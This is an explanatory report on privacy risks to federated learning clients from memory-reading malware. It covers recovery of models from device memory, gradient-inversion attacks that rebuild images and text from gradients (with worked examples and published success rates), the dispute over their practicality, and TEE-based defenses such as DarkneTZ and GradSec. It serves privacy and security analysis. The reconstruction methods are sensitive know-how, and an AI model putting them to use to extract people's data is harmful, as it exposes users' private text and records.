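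The number of people exposed is limited for now. Fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall in September 2026, according to The BL:UF. Microsoft has also been testing Context Vault, which TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* describes as a reined-in alternative. In November, the German news report *Windows 11* (2026) said Microsoft apparently planned to offer Recall more widely after some changes.

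A federated client could have the same weakness if it kept its training examples in a strongly protected store but trained on them in an ordinary process. The risk would be greater on a PC than on a phone, where the sandbox should keep other apps out of that process. Federated clients would find it hard to copy Microsoft's sign-in requirement, because they train unattended.

### Models recovered during training

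*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) provides the most relevant evidence on training. It aims to help investigators examine models that keep learning after release, such as one in a self-driving car that has crashed. The developer's original copy no longer matches the model that made the decision, so investigators need the copy in the device's memory.

The AiP software starts from complete copies of a computer's main memory and GPU memory. Malware would generally need control of the operating system to make such copies. Its developers tested AiP on a Linux PC with 16 GB of RAM and an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, using five types of model in three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most popular machine-learning frameworks. AiP recovered all 30 models completely, and the copies were exactly as accurate as the originals. The models had between about 920,000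 and 94.6 million weights. Google's keyboard model, with 1.4 million weights, falls within that range. Recovery took between 74 seconds and almost six hours, and was usually much faster for PyTorch.

Weights in GPU memory are long runs of numbers with no markers between layers. AiP can interpret them because the framework keeps records in main memory of each layer's name, shape and location. These records make a model in memory easier to recognize, at least when the developer used a common framework.

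In a further experiment, the researchers trained two models continuously and copied the computer's memory every five minutes, ten times for each model. AiP recovered the complete model from all 20 copies, and the recovered models matched the accuracy of the running ones, so the constant changes to the weights evidently did not prevent recovery. The researchers say AiP can also recover the data entering a model's first layer, such as the pixels of an image, but they give no success rate. During training, that data would be a batch of training examples.

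The recovery tests covered weights but not gradients, which would be harder to catch because each batch's gradients normally replace the last, while the weights stay in memory throughout training. A single copy of memory would contain the gradients of one batch at most, and perhaps only some of them. The difference between two copies of the weights taken five minutes apart would reflect the combined effect of many batches, as a model update does. Research on how much either could reveal about the training data has mostly started from gradients the researchers already had.

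AiP also found old data that the program had not erased. In one TensorFlow test, it discarded 849 blocks of data that looked valid but had broken links or were no longer in use. Leftover gradients could presumably persist in the same way, but the study did not examine what the discarded blocks contained.

These results apply best to hospitals, banks and other institutions, whose federated clients may well run PyTorch or TensorFlow on Linux machines with Nvidia GPUs. Phones use different software, so AiP would need new descriptions of how that software arranges its data. Oygenblik and colleagues expect that such descriptions can be written for most frameworks. They acknowledge that TEEs restrict access to the memory AiP needs, but AiP could still recover a model if someone copied the protected memory.

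## Laboratory attempts to reconstruct data from gradients

Most studies of gradient inversion assume the attacker is a curious server that receives the client's update. Malware on the client could also see the individual training steps, so some limits that protect data from a server would not protect it from malware.

### Why gradients carry data

A layer's weight gradient is its error signal multiplied by its input (dWₗ = δₗ · Aₗ₋₁). In a dense layer, where every input feeds every neuron, each neuron usually has a bias, a constant added to its result. The bias gradient is the error signal alone. Sami, Sen and colleagues explain in *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that if only one input has passed through a neuron, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives that input.

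Suppose a neuron receives two numbers, 0.8 and 0.2, such as the brightness of two pixels, and its error signal is −0.5. The weight gradient is then (−0.4, −0.1) and the bias gradient is −0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (0.8, 0.2), the original input. The division fails only when the error signal is zero.

An attacker who has the weights from before and after a training step can calculate the gradient. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and a step changes the weights from (1.00, 2.00) to (1.04, 2.01). Subtracting the new weights from the old ones gives (−0.04, −0.01), and dividing by 0.1 gives the gradient, (−0.4, −0.1). This works for plain gradient descent. Other common training methods also use earlier gradients to set the size of each step, so the subtraction reveals the gradient less directly.

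Batches make recovery harder. If the batch also contains a second input, (0.1, 0.9), with an error signal of 0.3, the two weight gradients add up to (−0.37, 0.17) and the two bias gradients to −0.2. Dividing the summed weight gradient by the summed bias gradient now gives (1.85, −0.85), which resembles neither input and is impossible for brightness values between 0 and 1. The gradients of other neurons in the layer contain different mixtures of the same two inputs, so the information may still be there, but the attacker has to separate the inputs.

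Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, explain how gradients can also leak labels in a classifier, a model that chooses among fixed answers. In the last layer, the error signal for a wrong answer is its predicted probability, and the error signal for the correct answer is its predicted probability minus 1. Only the correct answer has a negative error signal, so for a single example the signs of the gradient reveal the label.

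### Gradient matching

Dividing gradients is rarely enough for a modern network, which trains on batches and has many layers that are not dense. In 2019, an attack called Deep Leakage from Gradients replaced the division with a search. The attacker needs the model's current weights and the victim's gradient, g. The attacker makes a random guess at the input, computes the gradient that the guess would produce, and repeatedly adjusts the guess to bring the two gradients closer together:

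x̂ = the x that minimizes d(∇L(x), g)

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient for the guess x, d measures the distance between two gradients, and x̂ is the reconstruction.

The original attack worked on simple networks such as LeNet, a small image classifier. Later attacks reconstructed larger images by comparing the directions of the two gradients and favoring images whose neighboring pixels are similar. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) note in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that the basic search has hardly changed since 2019. Newer attacks mostly differ in what they assume the attacker knows and can do.

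Text is harder to recover than images because a search cannot change a word by small amounts, as it can a pixel's brightness. *LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022) therefore alternates two kinds of search. One adjusts the numbers that represent the words, and the other rearranges the words, using a separate language model to find the order that reads most naturally. LAMP recovered up to five times as many correct word pairs as earlier attacks and was the first to recover text from batches of more than one example.

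### Text from half a percent of a gradient

LAMP used the gradient of the whole model. Li, Xu and Dras (2024), in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, investigated how much of that gradient an attacker needs. This matters for memory scraping because malware might capture only part of a gradient, or a design might protect only some layers.

The researchers mainly targeted BERT, an older Google language model, in a version with about 109 million weights. They trained it to judge whether sentences are grammatical, using the CoLA dataset, and whether film reviews are positive, using SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. For each dataset, they took ten random batches and tried to reconstruct the text from selected parts of the gradient. They scored the results with ROUGE, which measures overlap with the original text from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 counts matching words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series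 of matching words in the right order.

The gradient from one of BERT's 12 layers, with 6.47% of the weights, was enough to recover a substantial amount of the text. The middle layers revealed the most, with layers 6 to 9 each giving results comparable to the full gradient. Li and colleagues then tried single components of a layer's attention block, the part that relates words to each other. Each component has 589,824 weights, or 0.54% of the model. Most gave ROUGE-L scores above 50, and a few in the middle layers nearly matched the full gradient. These results are for the CoLA dataset, with one sentence at a time.

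Li and colleagues also tested differential privacy, using a standard method that limits the size of each example's gradient and then adds random noise. The table shows the results for SST-2, again with one sentence at a time. The single component is from the first layer. F1 and MCC measure how well the model does its own task, and an MCC of 0 means its answers are no better than guessing.

| ε | ROUGE-L, full gradient | ROUGE-L, 0.54% component | Model's F1 | Model's MCC |
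|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 68.3 | 64.5 | 0.891 | 0.773 |
| 574.55 | 68.3 | 56.0 | 0.855 | 0.709 |
| 9.38 | 66.8 | 58.4 | 0.71 | 0.285 |
| 1.87 | 64.9 | 59.4 | 0.675 | 0 |

The strongest noise made the model useless but barely affected the attack. Li and colleagues concluded that this defense is inadequate for text.

That conclusion needs replication because the result is hard to explain. The method limits each example's gradient to a length of 1. At ε = 1.87, it then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every number in the gradient. Over 109 million numbers, the noise would be about 5,000 times as long as the gradient, yet two-thirds of a sentence reportedly survived. The finding about partial gradients does not depend on the noise test.

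The tests were also small, with batches of one, two or four sentences averaging fewer than 25 words. The short sentences are less of a limitation for phones, since many typed messages are short. The tasks were classification, whereas a phone keyboard learns to predict the next word.

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found that the gradient of one block of the image classifier GoogleNet, with 2.27% of its weights, gave better image reconstructions than the full gradient. They explain that a small, informative part of the gradient is easier for the search to match than the whole.

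### Attacks on newer language models

In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) attacked a much larger and more recent model, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, while it learned to predict the next word. Their method uses the same kind of formula as the dense layer. In an attention block, the weight gradient is the numerical representations of the words multiplied by the error signals, so it contains only combinations of the representations of words in the batch. TIGER searches for text whose representations fit this pattern, so it does not have to match the full gradient.

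The researchers used passages from Wikipedia, each 16 tokens long. The table shows the ROUGE-1 scores for several batch sizes and amounts of noise.

| Passages in the batch | No noise | Noise of 0.00001 | Noise of 0.0001 | Noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

Without noise, the attack recovered almost everything, even from eight passages at once. An earlier attack, DAGER, also did well without noise but recovered nothing once the researchers added any. Noise had little effect on the model's accuracy until it exceeded 0.01, so a developer could use any of the levels in the table. They are too weak to hide a passage on its own, but at the highest level an attacker recovers only a fifth to two-fifths of the words in a larger batch.

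Longer text did little to protect the data. With slight noise, TIGER scored 91.2 on one passage of 128 tokens but 39.7 on eight passages of 16 tokens, which have the same total length. TIGER also worked when the researchers stored the gradient in a less precise 16-bit format that developers use to save memory, with the score for batches of four falling only from 99.1 to 94.5.

Kalikman and colleagues reported some of the strongest results for reconstructing text from gradients, but their conditions favored the attacker. They started from the exact gradient of a single training step and ran each attack on a data-center GPU. The attack also needs gradients for the model's attention weights, which do not exist when a developer freezes those weights and trains only a small adapter, as Geyko and colleagues did on an iPhone.

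Adapters can still leak training data. Sami and colleagues recovered large batches of small images from adapter gradients alone, but they assumed a malicious server that had altered the model before sending it to clients. The alterations let images pass through the frozen layers almost unchanged, so the adapters' gradients captured them. Malware that only reads memory could not make these changes.

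### Do the attacks work in realistic training?

Several research groups doubt that gradient inversion is a serious threat in practice. Du and colleagues tested attacks on images under conditions closer to real federated learning, where a client trains for several steps, so its update reflects a sum of different gradients rather than just one.

In one study, researchers scored reconstructed images with LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a person, and treated scores above 0.1 as unrecognizable. For batches of four small images, the score was 0.019 after one local step, 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. The attacks they tested worked well only for images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30. Even recognizable reconstructions lost details that might be private, such as the time on a clock.

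The attacks also became weaker as the model learned. Du and colleagues attacked nine image models over 100 rounds of training and found that the risk was mostly in the early rounds. For one model, VGG-11, reconstructions were consistently poor after about 15 rounds. Clients can weaken the attacks by compressing the update before sending it. In one test, storing each number in 2 bits defeated the attacks and reduced the model's accuracy by no more than 5%.

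Zhu and colleagues tested nine attacks. Many could reconstruct good images from the gradient of one example or one batch, but they performed poorly once clients trained for several steps. The most effective attack required the server to insert two extra layers into the model, which badly damaged training.

The doubts extend to text. Wang and Li, in *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found a mistake in the code behind earlier attacks, including LAMP. Language models usually train with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the values passing through the network. The code computed the victim's gradient in evaluation mode, which turns dropout off and makes the gradient easier to match. LAMP recovered much less after the mistake was corrected. Li and colleagues built their partial-gradient attack on LAMP's published code, so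 their results may have the same problem.

Dropout is probably not a dependable defense, though. Valadi and colleagues cite work showing that when batches are very small, attackers can infer which values dropout removed. Wang and Li also reported that larger models were harder to attack. TIGER has since recovered text from a model with 4 billion weights, but only from single-step gradients, so this result does not answer Wang and Li's objection about several local steps.

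Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) replied to the skeptics in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*. They surveyed published federated learning projects and found that developers use batches of 16 to 64 examples and often either one local step or one pass through the client's data. Their attack, FedLeak, matches only the largest half of the gradient's values and adjusts its steps to avoid overshooting. They tested it mainly on models already trained on other images, which are harder to attack than untrained models.

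The FedLeak paper scores reconstructions with PSNR, on which higher is better. It takes a score of 20 or more to mean that an attacker can recover the content of nearly all images, and a score between 10 and 15 to mean only a small portion. FedLeak scored 22.2 on batches of 64 photographs of skin lesions. On microscope images of lung and colon tissue, in batches of 16, it scored 18.4 after one local step and 13.6 after 12. Three volunteers compared reconstructed tissue images with the originals and judged that 20.4% showed the same content, compared with 0.35% for an earlier attack.

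Fan and colleagues showed that pretrained weights and ordinary batch sizes are not enough to protect images. However, their results support skeptics who doubt that reconstruction works after local training, because most of the images' content was lost after 12 steps (one pass through 200 images).

Researchers disagree about why attacks fail. Fan and colleagues argue that a model usually has many more weights than an image has pixels, so the gradient nearly always identifies the image, and earlier attacks failed because they searched badly. If so, better searches will keep improving the attacks. Others argue that the gradient sometimes doesn't contain enough information. Du and colleagues proved that when the batch contains more numbers than the model has weights, different batches can produce the same gradient. Ten color images of 224 by 224 pixels contain more numbers than a model with 1.4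 million weights, the size of Google's keyboard model, has weights. Text takes up far less space, so this limit offers little protection for a keyboard.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, extend this kind of argument to complete updates after local training. They prove that under certain conditions a batch has near neighbors that would produce exactly the same update, so an attacker cannot be sure which one is real. They acknowledge that the neighbors may be almost identical to the original. In that case, a reconstructed photograph of a person would still show their face.

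Valadi and colleagues tried to determine whether reconstruction fails because the search is poor or because the information is missing. They started from random noise, moved gradually toward the true image, and checked whether each step in that direction improved the gradient match more than random steps did. If it did not, an attacker would have nothing to guide the search. They also gave the attacker favorable conditions: one image at a time, a known label, a single training step and no dropout.

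Most of the modern image models tested resisted the attack. Of five models trained on full-sized images, only Swin-T gave a reconstruction with recognizable structure. The reconstruction from its successor, SwinV2-T, showed only traces of color. All three object detectors tested also resisted the attack during normal training. Small design changes, such as reordering the operations within one network's blocks, could determine whether the attack worked.

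In some resistant models, the match improved in the direction of the true image but the attack still failed, so a better search might succeed. The study also excluded attackers who know what the client's data generally looks like. Valadi and colleagues mention one attack that uses such knowledge, GradViT, which reconstructed full-sized images from a type of model that resisted their own attacks. Most of the study's authors work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that develops federated learning software, so they have a commercial interest in the findings.

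The dispute over gradient inversion has affected at least one real project. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to the hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, the Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the weights each provider shared might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the project was not extended. The model used tables of patient data, while most of the evidence for and against these attacks concerns images. Swedish authorities have since become more favorable to federated learning, as long as its users assess the risks.

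### What changes when the attacker is on the device

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Leakage Resilient Federated Learning*, distinguish between attackers who could read gradients on the server, on the client after local training, and on the client during local training. *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* (2023) uses the same division and assumes that a compromised server cannot obtain the gradients produced during local training. Malware on the client might obtain them, which would remove several of the limits that the skeptics identified.

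| What weakens the attack | Against the server | Against malware that reads every training step |
|---|---|---|
| Several local steps | Strong protection in most tests | None, because each step's gradient is visible |
| Compressing the update before sending it | Strong protection in some tests | None, because compression happens after training |
| Keeping the batch size and learning rate secret | Some protection | Probably little, because the device needs these settings to train |
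| Large batches | Some protection | The same, if the device computes only one gradient per batch |
| Pretrained or well-trained weights | Some protection | The same |
| A model design that resists inversion | Strong protection for some image models | The same |

The loss of the first protection matters most because the number of local steps is the skeptics' best-supported objection, and FedLeak only partly overcame it. An attacker who can read each step has an exact gradient from a single batch, as in the early laboratory studies.

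Valadi and colleagues' results carry over better because they already assumed a single step and a single image. The resistance they found therefore comes from the model and would remain on the device. TIGER's results also carry over, but its attack succeeded. It recovered text from the exact gradient of one batch, which malware on a client would have access to if the client trained all of the model's weights.

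The effect of batch size depends partly on whether the attacker can read a separate gradient for each example. Wei and colleagues assume that an attacker on the client can, and in their demonstrations on three image datasets this made reconstruction faster and better. Ordinary training usually computes only the combined gradient of the batch, so the separate gradients never exist in memory. They do exist when a client limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise to it, a defense that Wei and colleagues propose, but they are free of noise only briefly. Noise that the client adds only to the finished update does not protect against an attacker who reads gradients during training.

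Reading every step would also be hard, because each gradient lasts so briefly. Malware that copied the weights only every few minutes, as Oygenblik and colleagues did, would be in much the same position as a server. It could still collect more over time. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have studied leakage that accumulates over several rounds, and malware in a phone's firmware could be present for every round.

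Few researchers have tested these attacks from the client's side. In the closest experiment, Ait Messaoud and colleagues adapted three attacks designed for servers and ran them on a client training LeNet-5, a small image classifier. All three succeeded when no layers were protected. Membership inference reached an AUC of 0.95 and property inference reached 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. LeNet-5 is much simpler than the models that resisted in Valadi and colleagues' tests, so these scores probably overstate the risk for a modern image model.

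Gradients matter most to malware that cannot read the training examples. *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) assumes such an attacker, who can intercept a compromised client's update but cannot reach its data. If protected hardware held the examples while the gradients stayed in ordinary memory, malware could still read the gradients from every step. If the malware arrived after the app had deleted the examples, it would have only the finished update, and training for several local steps would again provide protection.

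## Which federated learning protections cover the client's memory

Federated learning's usual protections mainly keep an update private on its way to the server and after it arrives, so malware that can read every training step gets to the data before most of them take effect. The table shows when each protection starts to apply on an ordinary client, one that trains outside a TEE.

| Protection | When it starts to apply | What malware can still read in the client's memory |
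|---|---|---|
| Encryption in storage | When the app saves an example, until a program opens it | New examples before the app saves them, and every example in use during training |
| Encryption in transit | When the client encrypts a message to the server | Examples, weights, activations, gradients and the finished update |
| Secure aggregation | After training, when the client masks its update | All of the above, plus the secrets that generate the masks |
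| Homomorphic encryption | After training, when the client encrypts its update | Examples, weights, activations, gradients and the unencrypted update |
| Noise added on the device | After each batch or after all the training, depending on the design | Examples, and any gradient or update that does not have its noise yet |
| Noise added by the server | After the update reaches the server | Everything the client computes, including the update |

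None of these measures protects the training examples while the client is computing with them. They differ in how soon they protect the results.

### Masks, encryption and noise

In secure aggregation, each pair of phones agrees on a secret seed and uses it to generate the same random mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the updates (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022, *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning*).

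Suppose three phones have updates of 2, 5 and 1. Phones 1 and 2 share the mask 7, phones 1 and 3 share 4, and phones 2 and 3 share 9.

- Phone 1 sends 2 + 7 + 4 = 13
- Phone 2 sends 5 − 7 + 9 = 7
- Phone 3 sends 1 − 4 − 9 = −12

The server adds 13, 7 and −12 to get 8, the sum of the three updates. Real systems repeat this for every number in the update, and wrap the numbers around at a fixed limit so that the server learns nothing useful from a masked value. But phone 1 needs 2, 7 and 4 in its memory to calculate 13, so malware there can still read the update.

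Homomorphic encryption lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Clients normally encrypt their models after training, so the unencrypted version exists on the client first. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any calculation on encrypted data, so a client could in principle train a model whose weights it cannot read. This would hide the shared model, but the client's own examples would normally still be in its memory unencrypted. Duy and colleagues say the heavy computation required has led many researchers to use trusted execution environments (TEEs) instead.

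The decryption key creates a further risk. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) explains that the server should not be able to decrypt a single client's contribution, so designers have to decide who else holds the key. If every client has a copy, malware on one could endanger the others. Some designs split the key among the participants, and Liu and colleagues note that an attacker then has to corrupt more of them.

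Noise can take effect earlier than masks or encryption if the client adds it to every batch's gradient, but it also greatly reduces accuracy. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, the companies that had used noise on the device relied on very large numbers of reports, up to a billion when Snap trained a spam classifier.

As a common compromise, each phone adds a small share of the noise, and secure aggregation combines the shares. If 500 phones divide the noise equally, each share is about 1/22 the size of the total, because independent noise grows with the square root of the number of contributors. The noise therefore protects the sum well but protects the update on any one phone much less.

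The protection from noise added on the device also depends on the program that adds it. *DataGuard* (2026), a hardware design for private training, guards against a federation operator that supplies a training program that could leave out the noise or send out the raw data. It assumes that the client's hardware and system software are trustworthy and does not address vulnerabilities in them, so it offers no defense against malware that controls the operating system.

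### Why steal gradients when the examples are there?

An attacker who can read the training batch has little reason to steal its gradient. The client calculates the gradient from the batch and the current weights, so the gradient reveals nothing about the user that the batch doesn't. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* similarly says that model updates contain "strictly no additional information about the user" compared with the training data, and typically much less.

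Training examples are also smaller than gradients and easier to use, at least in a keyboard app. Google's next-word model learned from 600 million sentences typed by 1.5 million users, an average of 400 each. At around 50 bytes a sentence, each user's text would be about 20 KB. A gradient for the same model is about 5.6 MB, and the client produces a new one for every batch. A thief who took gradients would have to move hundreds of times more data, then try to reconstruct text that malware could have copied directly. Bonawitz and colleagues noted that updates to language models can be larger than the raw data, although they were concerned with network traffic.

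A hospital's archive of scans may be much larger than the model, which would make a model update easier to smuggle out than the archive. The update would still be a poor substitute for the scans, because it blends many of them together, and malware on the machine could copy selected records instead.

A defense that hides the gradients but leaves the examples in ordinary memory therefore achieves very little against this attacker.

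This argument covers only the device owner's data. The weights the server sends reflect other people's data, which the owner's examples would not reveal. An attacker interested in those people would gain roughly the same access from malware on a client as from joining the federation as an ordinary participant.

### When the examples are out of reach

Gradients become valuable to an attacker who cannot get the training examples. Designers may create this situation by keeping the examples in protected hardware and running part of the training outside it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* described the pressure to do this in 2019, when trusted execution environments (TEEs) had little memory and could not use GPUs or machine-learning chips. It listed how to divide the work between TEEs, cloud servers and client devices as an open question.

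Deleting the examples creates fewer opportunities than it might seem, because the gradients usually disappear first. Bonawitz and colleagues said their scheduler could train repeatedly on the same old records until those records expired, so an example could outlast the gradients from many rounds.

If a trained model stays on the device after the app has deleted the data, as a personal adapter might, the model becomes the more useful target. According to *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), a report by Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), a local model may partly memorize the personal data used to train it. Someone who also had the weights from before training could recover the finished update, but not the gradients of single batches.

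Other attackers are never on the machine that holds the examples. Lee, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance*, studied a model that identifies circuit parts in electron microscope images of computer chips. Competing companies could train it together to detect tampered or counterfeit chips, but the images reveal valuable designs. Lee and colleagues recovered images using gradients estimated from the model's weights, although the complex model and high-resolution images made this harder.

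The threat model treats the server and the clients as equally untrusted and includes attackers who intercept communication between them. Encryption in transit helps against interception, and secure aggregation helps against a curious server, because in both cases the attacker is after information that has already left the owner's machine.

### Data that the operating system sees first

Even a client that hid both its examples and its gradients would be exposed where data enter the device. When someone types on an Android phone, the text goes from the touchscreen through the operating system to the keyboard app. The app saves a record in its example store, and in Google's 2019 design the training program fetched that record through Android's system for passing messages between programs. A compromised operating system can copy the text at any of these points. Speech and photos take a similar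 route from the microphone and camera.

Training inside a TEE does not remove this problem. Duy and colleagues explain that developers usually split a program into trusted and untrusted parts, and the untrusted part can reach the trusted one only through a strictly controlled interface. The interface can limit what leaves the TEE, but the training examples still come in from the untrusted part.

Designers could avoid this for some data by connecting a sensor directly to protected hardware. This suits a fingerprint because only the program that checks it needs to see it, and Ait Messaoud and colleagues list biometric authentication among the established uses of TEEs. But a typed message has to reach the messaging app and appear on the screen, so ordinary software would see it anyway.

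A compromised operating system can copy only what passes through it after the compromise. If an app had already locked six months of typing inside protected hardware, malware that arrived today could copy new messages but not the old ones. Protecting the example store and the training therefore helps most when the store holds a long history. It helps much less on a device with malware in its firmware from the start, like the tablets infected with Keenadu, because the malware could have copied each message as the user typed it.

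Protected hardware could give the shared model more protection, because the weights come from the server, which could encrypt them so that only the trusted execution environment (TEE) can decrypt them. The weights would then never have to appear in ordinary memory.

Institutions also have more ways to protect their data, because they can collect it on one machine and train the model on another. A hospital could encrypt its scans on a separate system and release the key only to a TEE on the training server. An attacker who controlled the training server's operating system would then still have to compromise the TEE or the separate system to get the scans.

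### What designers and regulators say about compromised clients

Researchers often use "client-side threat" for something other than malware. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of privacy attacks and defenses, describes curious clients that intercept other clients' communications with the server to reconstruct their data. This description does not cover malware that spies on the client's own user.

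*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* includes compromised devices in its table of threats, which defines the attacker at the client as someone with root access, "either by design or by compromising the device". This attacker can inspect everything the server sends, including successive versions of the model, and may also tamper with training. According to the table, TEEs may limit what the attacker can see and do. The table does not list the owner's training examples as exposed, presumably because federated learning did not put them on the device.

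The table also covers the finished model. An attacker with partial control of a phone can only send inputs to the model and see its answers, while an attacker with full control can inspect the model itself.

Ait Messaoud and colleagues address the gap most directly, writing that secure aggregation, differential privacy and homomorphic encryption "do not prevent privacy attacks launched by compromised or malicious clients". They consider the risk serious because Android has millions of lines of code, which gives attackers many places to look for a flaw. They had a reason to stress the problem because they were introducing a defense for clients, but the point at which each protection takes effect supports their claim.

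Official guidance mostly concerns what clients send. *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, tells organizations to assess the risk of an attacker observing gradients, changes in the model over time or a single client's update. Malware in a client's memory could observe all of these. However, the remedies suggested in *Federated learning*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, include secure aggregation and homomorphic encryption, which protect values sent to the server.

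AEPD and EDPS warn that attackers could hack local models on client devices. They also say these devices are hard to protect because their owners generally lack an organization's expertise and resources. They make this second point about attackers who corrupt the shared model, but it applies equally to theft. Their report does not represent an EDPS policy position.

Their recommended safeguards include encrypting stored data to protect against attacks that compromise a device. This helps if someone steals a phone that is switched off, or if malware can copy files but cannot get the key. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are the only measure they list that is designed to protect data from the rest of the device while a program is using it.

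Guidance on federated learning can reasonably concentrate on the risks that federated learning adds, since organizations already have to secure their computers. AEPD and EDPS advise using "classic" security measures alongside the specialized ones. But a phone's owner has to apply many of the classic measures and may not know that the phone is training a model.

In July 2026 Singapore's data protection commission released a guide to federated learning for businesses, according to MLex's *Singapore launches new privacy-enhancing technology guides, expands PET Sandbox* (2026). The companion *Federated Learning Deployment Guide*, from the government's technology agency, GovTech, covers projects between institutions. Its example system uses PyTorch, one of the two frameworks in which Oygenblik and colleagues recovered complete models from memory.

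GovTech's *Privacy and Security Controls*, the companion's security chapter, lists seven risks and a control for each, but omits malware that reads a participant's memory. The chapter advises organizers to revoke the certificate of any compromised participant, which keeps the attacker out of later rounds but does not protect data already stolen.

Its advice on tampered software is more useful against memory scraping at an institution. It recommends fixing the version of every component, scanning for known vulnerabilities, and checking digital signatures before running anything. Fixing versions works only if the project specifies the exact code, not just a version label, because attackers can redirect a label to malicious code, as they did in the tj-actions attack.

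## Prototypes that train inside a trusted execution environment

Since 2020, several research groups have built prototypes that do part of a federated client's work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). They run on cheap hardware, often with moderate overhead. Most hide weights and gradients but leave the user's training examples in ordinary memory, so they protect the model's owner and the other participants more than the owner of an infected phone.

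### How much fits in secure memory

Phones and small devices have little secure memory. Ait Messaoud and colleagues say a program in TrustZone can use only 3 to 5 MB. The HiKey 960, a development board that two of the prototypes run on, has 16 MiB (about 17 MB). *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) reports up to 30 MB in some scenarios. TrustZone sets no maximum, according to Mo and colleagues, but manufacturers keep the secure area small because a larger one gives attackers more to attack.

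To train a layer, a device needs room for the layer's weights, a gradient of the same size and, for every example in the batch, the layer's inputs, outputs and error signals. At four bytes per number, the total in bytes is roughly:

memory = 4 × [2 × weights + batch size × (inputs + 2 × outputs)]

Ait Messaoud and colleagues used LeNet-5, a small image classifier whose last layer has 768 inputs, 100 outputs and 76,800 weights. With a batch of 32 images, that layer needs 4 × [153,600 + 30,976] = 738,304 bytes, or about 0.7 MB, which agrees with their measurement. The first layer has only 900 weights but needs about 1.1 MB, because its inputs are whole images. Smaller batches therefore save a lot of memory in the first layer and very little in the last.

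By the same calculation, Google's keyboard model, with 1.4 million weights, would need about 11 MB for its weights and gradient, before counting activations. That might just fit in the HiKey board's secure memory, but not in 5 MB. The language model that Geyko and colleagues trained on an iPhone needed 4.7 GB, about 280 times the board's secure memory.

Speed is a problem too, because a TEE on an ordinary device cannot use the GPU securely. In *TEESlice*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say that running an entire model in a TEE can make it up to 50 times slower. Some data-center GPUs now have their own protected mode, but one of them, Nvidia's H100, cost about $30,000 in June 2024, when a powerful consumer card cost less than $2,000. Designers have therefore had to choose which parts of a model to hide in the TEE.

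### Choosing which layers to hide

In *DarkneTZ*, Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) hid the last layers of image classifiers in a TEE. They assumed that an attacker, such as the device's owner, malicious software or a compromised operating system, controls everything outside the TEE. They mainly wanted to protect the people whose data had trained the model before it reached the device. A network's early layers learn general features, such as the colors in a picture, while the last layers learn more about the particular task and reveal the most about which records were in the training data.

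DarkneTZ splits each pass through the model in two. An ordinary program runs the early layers and puts their output in a buffer that the normal and secure worlds share. A program in the secure world reads the buffer, runs the remaining layers and returns only the prediction. The secure program also decrypts the weights of those layers, using a key that stays in the TEE. The device can also fine-tune the model this way.

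Hiding only the output layer in secure memory left membership inference no better than random guessing and added 3% overhead on the device. Filling the secure memory with as many layers as possible added up to 10%.

Ait Messaoud and colleagues, who built GradSec from DarkneTZ's code, found that image reconstruction relied mostly on the early layers and membership inference on the last ones, while property inference could use almost any layer. DarkneTZ can shield only consecutive layers, so it has to shield layers 2 to 5 of the five-layer LeNet-5 to block both reconstruction and membership inference. GradSec can shield layers 2 and 5 alone, which uses 30% less secure memory and 8% less training time.

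For each shielded layer, GradSec keeps the weights, inputs, outputs and error signals in the TEE. This is meant to stop an attacker from getting the gradient either by calculating it from the error signals and inputs or by comparing the weights before and after a training step.

GradSec defends against property inference by moving a window of neighboring layers through the network from one round to the next. The best schedule the researchers found for a two-layer window covered layers 1 and 2 in 20% of rounds, layers 2 and 3 in 10%, layers 3 and 4 in 60%, and layers 4 and 5 in 10%.

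| Attack on LeNet-5 | Shielded layers | Result without shield | Result with shield | Extra training time | Secure memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 2 | Image recovered | Blurry image | 20% | 0.57 MB |
| Membership inference | 5 | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.85 | 212% | 0.70 MB |
| Both of the above | 2 and 5 | As above | As above | 235% | 1.27 MB |
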